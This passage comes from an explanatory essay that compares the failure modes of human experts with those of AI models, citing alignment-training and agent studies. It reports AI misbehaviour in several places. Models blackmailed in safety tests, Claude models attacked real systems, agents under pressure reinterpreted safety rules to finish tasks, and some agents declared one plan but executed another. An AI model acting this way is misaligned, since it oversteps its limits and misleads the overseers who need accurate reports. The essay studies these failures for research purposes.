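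Varied practice helped too. Most of Claude's earlier safety training was plain conversation. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to such conversations and varied the background instructions, without changing the users' requests, the model misbehaved less in the tests. Part of the original problem may have been that the model had learned to associate good behaviour with ordinary chat. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

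The model trained on advice may understand why blackmail is wrong, while the other may only avoid it. Hatano and Inagaki treated the ability to explain a skill as a sign of understanding, but this is weaker evidence in a model trained on explanations, because it could learn to write them without using them to decide what to do. Better evidence is that the training changed what the model did in a different role. Because the role and format changed, this test differed more from the training than Qwen3-8B's test did, although the temptation to get a good result by improper means was much the same.

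### How far does alignment training carry over?

These experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are now old, and newer evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the company had still not solved the problem.

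The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over much further than other training, but they too found that the most obvious kind carries over badly. Lindsey gives an informed judgement about what usually happens, without an experiment or a rate of success.

Experiments at OpenAI conflict with part of the Anthropic results. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and they report that such improvements survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar attempt with documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but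 this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agents, it made little difference which kind of document the model was trained on.

Differences between the documents may explain the disagreement. Anthropic wrote its own to describe one particular character in detail, while OpenAI used documents from an earlier study. The models and the later training also differed. The negative result still shows that documents about good behaviour are not a reliable remedy on their own.

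*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more positive evidence. AI agents developed training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and excessive agreement with the user. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But each method was still being tested on the problem it was designed to reduce. A new deception benchmark only tests more examples of deception, so success on it doesn't show how the model will behave in situations that encourage a kind of misbehavior nobody thought to measure.

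The security incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems were closer to that kind of test, because nobody had planned them. Anthropic was already using methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its safety training, and they didn't prevent the incidents. The methods may still have made such behaviour rarer. To find out, researchers would have to compare copies of the same model, trained with and without these methods, in a situation that the training didn't cover and its designers hadn't anticipated.

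## Differences between people and AI systems that limit the comparison

Some of the differences between people and AI systems determine whether a finding about people is evidence about AI systems at all.

### When does a human failure predict a machine's?

A similar error isn't enough. A driver and a navigation system may both choose the wrong road, the driver because of tiredness and the system because its map is out of date. Research on sleep would help predict the driver's mistakes but not the system's. The inference from people to machines needs a shared cause, so it has three premises:

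1. In people, a certain cause produces a certain failure.
2. The AI system has the same cause, or something that works in the same way.
3. Nothing else about the system stops that cause from having its usual effect.

If all three are true, the system will probably fail in a similar way. One way to check the second premise is to ask what would prevent the failure, because removing a shared cause should help both people and machines.

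Fixation on a familiar answer passes this test. In people, practice links a type of problem to an answer, and a new problem that looks the same brings that answer to mind. Training creates similar links in language models, and the models that had memorised riddles most closely were more likely to get the altered versions wrong. Removing the familiar cue helped both chess players and models. The third premise is less secure, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised many riddles and still solved most of the altered ones. The argument therefore predicts a tendency whose strength will vary between models.

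Fatigue fails the test, even though models can show similar effects. People who work too long slow down, miss things and cut corners. Models also seem to cut corners when they have to process a lot of text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that surrounding a mathematics problem with extra material shortened models' reasoning by up to 74% on average. Scores on a set of olympiad problems fell by 9% to 15% for four models, including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking.

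But the researchers had only added text; those models had not been working for longer. A model's weights (the numbers set in training) don't change as it writes, so a break that would help a tired person would change nothing in the model. Research on shift lengths and rest breaks is therefore no guide to how long an AI agent can safely work. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a more promising remedy than a break, in which a model repeatedly condenses its work into a short summary and continues from that.

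### Stress and threat

Stress is another cause of human error that may not affect models. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that people, groups and organisations under threat all take in less information and concentrate control, in a group's case among fewer people. They proposed that both changes push people, groups and organisations towards the response they have practised most.

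According to this threat-rigidity thesis, a familiar response might be exactly right when conditions change gradually, and harmful when change is so radical that earlier learning no longer applies. Staw and colleagues also predicted the opposite of rigidity, with more dissent and looser control, in groups that blame themselves for the threat or don't expect to overcome it. People often cite the thesis as if it showed that pressure makes everyone perform badly, which is a broader claim than Staw and colleagues made.

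The thesis came from a review of earlier research, and most of its evidence on individuals dated from the 1940s and 1950s. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that the thesis had become popular without much research on when it holds. The thesis can also be true only because of how rigidity is defined. *Resilience mechanisms at work* calls a habitual response to stress "rigidity" if it fails and "sustainability" if it works, so a rigid response can never count as coping well.

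Experiments provide more direct evidence that threat slows adaptation. *The effects of threat on complex decision-making* cites research in which people who might receive an electric shock were slower to adjust their choices. But stress can't explain every failure in an emergency. The airline pilots who faced a stall without warning followed the procedure less well, even though their anxiety did not rise significantly.

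A language model has no racing heart or stress hormones, but threatening words can still change what it does. *MemeEconomy* (2026) put agents based on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B in a simulation where they had to earn points called karma, and varied the pressure on them. A higher target alone shifted their behaviour by an average of 9.3 percentage points on the paper's measure. Most of the effect of pressure came from a warning that agents who missed the target would be removed. Telling the agents that they had been losing, and then blaming them for it, added nothing. The researchers added each element to the previous ones, so the test can't show what losing or blame would do without the threat of removal.

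Such experiments can easily mix the effects of pressure with those of instructions. *Under Pressure* (2026) sent small models follow-up messages in different emotional tones and found that the models' behaviour shifted. But the message meant to apply pressure also said that a narrow shortcut was acceptable, while the calm one asked for the most truthful answer. A model that simply followed these instructions could respond differently to the two messages, whatever their tone.

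Pressure can also come from the task itself. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes situations where following the rules becomes slower, harder or impossible as the work goes on. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) states that this pressure is not a psychological state, and that agents may continue to reason fluently while they reinterpret a safety rule to finish the task. This is very different from a pilot forgetting a step. Staw and colleagues predicted a return to well-practised responses, whereas the agents in these studies break rules, which could even depart from what they practised. The studies show that pressure can affect models, but they aren't evidence of threat-rigidity.

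### Memory and ageing

Chess masters lose most of their advantage in recall on scrambled boards because their working memory is limited. A language model doesn't have this limit, because its context, the text it can draw on as it writes, can hold hundreds of pages. It could copy a scrambled board from its context one piece at a time, so the human result is no reason to expect the model's recall to collapse.

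Models do have trouble using long contexts, though. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All 26 were less accurate with the longer documents, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

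The decline varies greatly between models. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), Grok-4.1 still scored above 50 with 2 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 had fallen below 30 with 1 million. Developers have since released newer versions of both, so these scores are mainly evidence of that variation.

*General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a specialised decision model called Jev all did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text. People also tend to remember the middle of a list less well than its beginning and end. But this similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same, because someone who forgets a word no longer has it available, while the model still has the whole text.

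*RecaLLM* (2026) reports a closer parallel to limited working memory. Models had to solve a mathematics problem and use the answer to look up an item in their context. They solved the mathematics well, but they were much worse at retrieving the item than when they could look it up directly. Even when the researchers supplied the right answer and the first words of the item, the models often copied the rest incorrectly.

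Human experts are partly protected from interruptions because they store familiar material in long-term memory, which is why doing other tasks hardly disturbed chess players' recall of a position. Experts should therefore be more vulnerable to interruptions in unfamiliar conditions. A model's recall may depend on the amount of text and the reasoning that come between reading the material and using it, even when the material is familiar.

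Findings about ageing are even harder to apply to AI systems. In people, speed of thought and working memory usually decline with age, while knowledge lasts longer. These changes are difficult to separate from the effects of expertise, because experts gain experience as they age. The clicking experiment with pilots had the same problem.

A model's weights don't deteriorate, but the information in them goes out of date as the world changes. That is why some models generate false denials of recent events. A physician who stopped reading journals ten years ago would have a similar problem, also caused by missing information. Studies of experts who fail to keep up with their field are therefore more relevant to AI than studies of declining mental speed.

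### Reputation and past choices

People who are responsible for a bad investment often put more money into it, a tendency called escalation of commitment. In a classic experiment, participants chose which of two company divisions should receive research funding, then learned how that division had performed and divided a second sum. They gave the most to a failing division they had chosen themselves.

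In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have superseded. The table shows how much of the $20 million second investment went to the division that had received the first.

| Who chose the division | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

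The model reduced its commitment to a bad choice, and did so slightly more when it had made that choice itself. People tend to do the opposite, committing more to a bad choice when it was their own. But the experiment is well known, so the model may have learned the right answer from descriptions of it.

Barkett and colleagues also had the model advise an executive. The results are doubtful as further evidence of rational judgement, though the researchers interpret them that way. The model never endorsed putting more money into a failing division, but it endorsed moving the money elsewhere only 12.6% of the time. When the division was doing well, it endorsed taking the new investment elsewhere 85.8% of the time, which seems strange.

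The model's behaviour changed when the prompt gave it a reputation to protect. When told to act as an executive who had championed a division for more than two decades, it put an average of 69% of a $50 million investment into that division, even though the division was failing. But the executive also had stock options tied to the division, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. Supporting the division could have been in this character's financial interest, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of attachment to a past choice. The model may also have been predicting what such a person would do.

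Two copies of the model escalated in 99.2% of trials when they decided together as equals, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. So a model with no reputation of its own can still escalate, depending on its role and who it works with.

An AI agent may also persist with a plan even without any concern for its reputation, because its earlier reasoning stays in its context and influences what it writes next. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on a grid puzzle whose conditions could change midway. Some agents committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules and did not revise it when conditions changed.

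Other agents have been more flexible, sometimes too flexible. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed substantially more tasks when they replanned once after exploring the websites they were using. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) is about agents that announce one plan and carry out another. An organisation can also give the work to a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the old plan, whereas a person can't forget having made a decision.

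### More cases, but no lasting lessons

A language model learns from far more cases than a person could meet in a lifetime, so evidence from human experts may overstate how often the model will perform poorly on rare cases. The model has also memorised more stock answers than a person has, so the same evidence may understate how often a small change to a familiar problem will lead it to a wrong answer.

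Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. A pilot who mishandles a stall may have learned from it by the next flight, but a model that is corrected in one conversation loses the correction in the next unless someone supplies notes. How people handle a problem the first time is therefore a better guide to models than how they handle it after several chances to learn. One advantage of fixed weights is that a long run of routine cases can't make the model permanently worse at catching unusual ones.

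### Many copies and many attempts

Asking several experts helps catch mistakes if they make different ones. Suppose three physicians each misdiagnose 10% of cases, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If three copies of a model all fail on the same 10% of cases, the majority will still be wrong 10% of the time. Real copies fall between these two cases, because some randomness in how they generate text makes their answers differ.

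Copies of a model can also share the same level of caution. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured how confident models had to be before they acted on their own rather than referring a decision to a person. This threshold differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and a model's size did not predict it. Physicians in a hospital vary in caution, but a hospital that relied on a single model would have much the same threshold everywhere. It could also correct every copy at once. Models in the study made nearly ideal decisions when they used extra reasoning and were told how bad each kind of error would be.

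Human experts can share weaknesses too, since they often attend the same courses and read the same manuals. Colgan's pilots, for example, all learned the same stall procedure. Shared weaknesses still make widespread failure more likely with AI.

AI systems can retry a task more easily than people can, which makes them more likely to succeed eventually. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. Retrying helps less if the model always fails on some tasks because it misses the same change in conditions every time. For example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest also averages 30%, but five attempts at each task would complete only about 49% of them.

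Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a program that passes its tests and hard for a research proposal. Some actions allow only one attempt: an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't try again, much like a pilot who makes a mistake close to the ground.

### Searching for failures

Outsiders can test a fixed copy of a model millions of times and build on whatever makes it fail, as researchers did with KataGo.

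Failure rates from a deliberate search for weaknesses make AI look more fragile than it would be if conditions changed by chance, so they are not comparable with those of people facing ordinary surprises. But the higher rate may be the relevant one for a system that attackers can study. Developers can also use the same methods to find weaknesses before release, which airlines cannot do with their pilots.

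### General principles or many narrow skills?

How far findings about people apply to AI systems also depends on what human expertise is. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable, but it can't adapt its method for square roots to a new kind of problem. In their view, intelligence means doing "more with less" by adapting a few compact ideas to many problems.

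The compact ideas depend on coarse-graining, which means replacing many details with a few quantities that still predict what will happen. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule. Krakauer and colleagues consider this kind of intelligence a clear feature of human reasoning but, as of 2025, unproven in language models.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that understanding a sentence can replace long training. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people and monkeys learned pairs of symbols that changed with the context. Both could learn the contexts by trial and error, and both developed similar patterns of brain activity as they did. But people could also develop the pattern within minutes of hearing an explanation.

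Kilov replies that this standard would exclude most of what human experts do, because they rely mainly on large collections of specific patterns. Even a scientist who makes several major discoveries may have been lucky as well as insightful. Kilov compares such scientists to people who get 15 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, and estimates that there would be about ten of them in 10,000. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens the point about luck.

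Another of Kilov's examples is Garry Kasparov, who beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 a month later, when both players had computers to help them. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The example gives only limited support to Kilov's account, because calculation is different from recognising stored patterns and a single short match is weak evidence.

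Several of Kilov's other examples are less favourable to the argument in the original studies, including the bridge experiment, the chess experiments by Bilalić and colleagues, and the accountants who supposedly struggled with a new tax law. The abstract of the accountant study, *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991), describes a different task, in which people read a decided tax case and then tackled a new problem.

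At first, experts and novices in that study were about equally good at transferring what they had read. Marchant and colleagues then added aids meant to encourage transfer, which helped the novices but made the experts transfer less. The most experienced experts seem to have fallen back on a well-practised rule that the aids brought to mind. This supports Kilov's view that expertise can get in the way, and it shows that a hint can backfire. But the drop caused by the aids doesn't establish that the experts ended up transferring less than the novices.

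The surgical evidence is also more mixed than Kilov suggests. Kilov cites *Randomized controlled trial of virtual reality simulator training* (Park, MacRae and colleagues, 2007) to show that simulator scores poorly predict clinical performance, and only two of the simulator's eight measures did match expert ratings. But the trial's main result was that 12 junior doctors who had practised on the simulator performed better on a live patient than 12 who had not. The trial therefore found some transfer, whereas Kilov's summary implies almost none. The evidence for transfer is fairly weak, because the reported *p*-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

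Other medical studies fit Kilov better. *Resident Endoscopy Experience Correlates Poorly with Performance on a Virtual Reality Simulator* found that experience with real patients was unrelated to most measures of performance on a simulator. In *Visual spatial ability correlates with efficiency of hand motion*, spatial ability predicted how well dental students performed a surgical procedure, but not how well trained surgeons did. For the surgeons, specific practice seems to have become more important than general ability.

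In *The robustness of medical expertise*, Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues (2002) gave heart and lung specialists cases from both fields. The specialists were faster and more accurate in their own field, but their explanations of the cases did not differ significantly between the two. Their way of reasoning therefore seemed to carry over, at least between two closely related fields.

If Krakauer and colleagues are right, experts can fall back on general principles when none of the cases they have learned fits. An AI model without such principles should then do worse than human experts in truly new conditions, and predictions based on human results would be too optimistic. If Kilov is right, people and models both depend mainly on the cases they have learned. Human failures would then be a better guide to how models fail, and whether people or models did better would depend on whose cases were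 closer to the new one.

Studies of networks' inner workings don't settle which view fits models. The arithmetic models relied on many narrow heuristics, but one taxi network contained an accurate map, and one orbit network represented Newtonian forces. A fairer test would be to explain a general principle in a sentence or two to both people and models, then measure how much each improved on cases the explanation didn't mention. The experiment with the computer agents didn't test this, because the statement that helped them described one specific change and gave them no general principle to apply.
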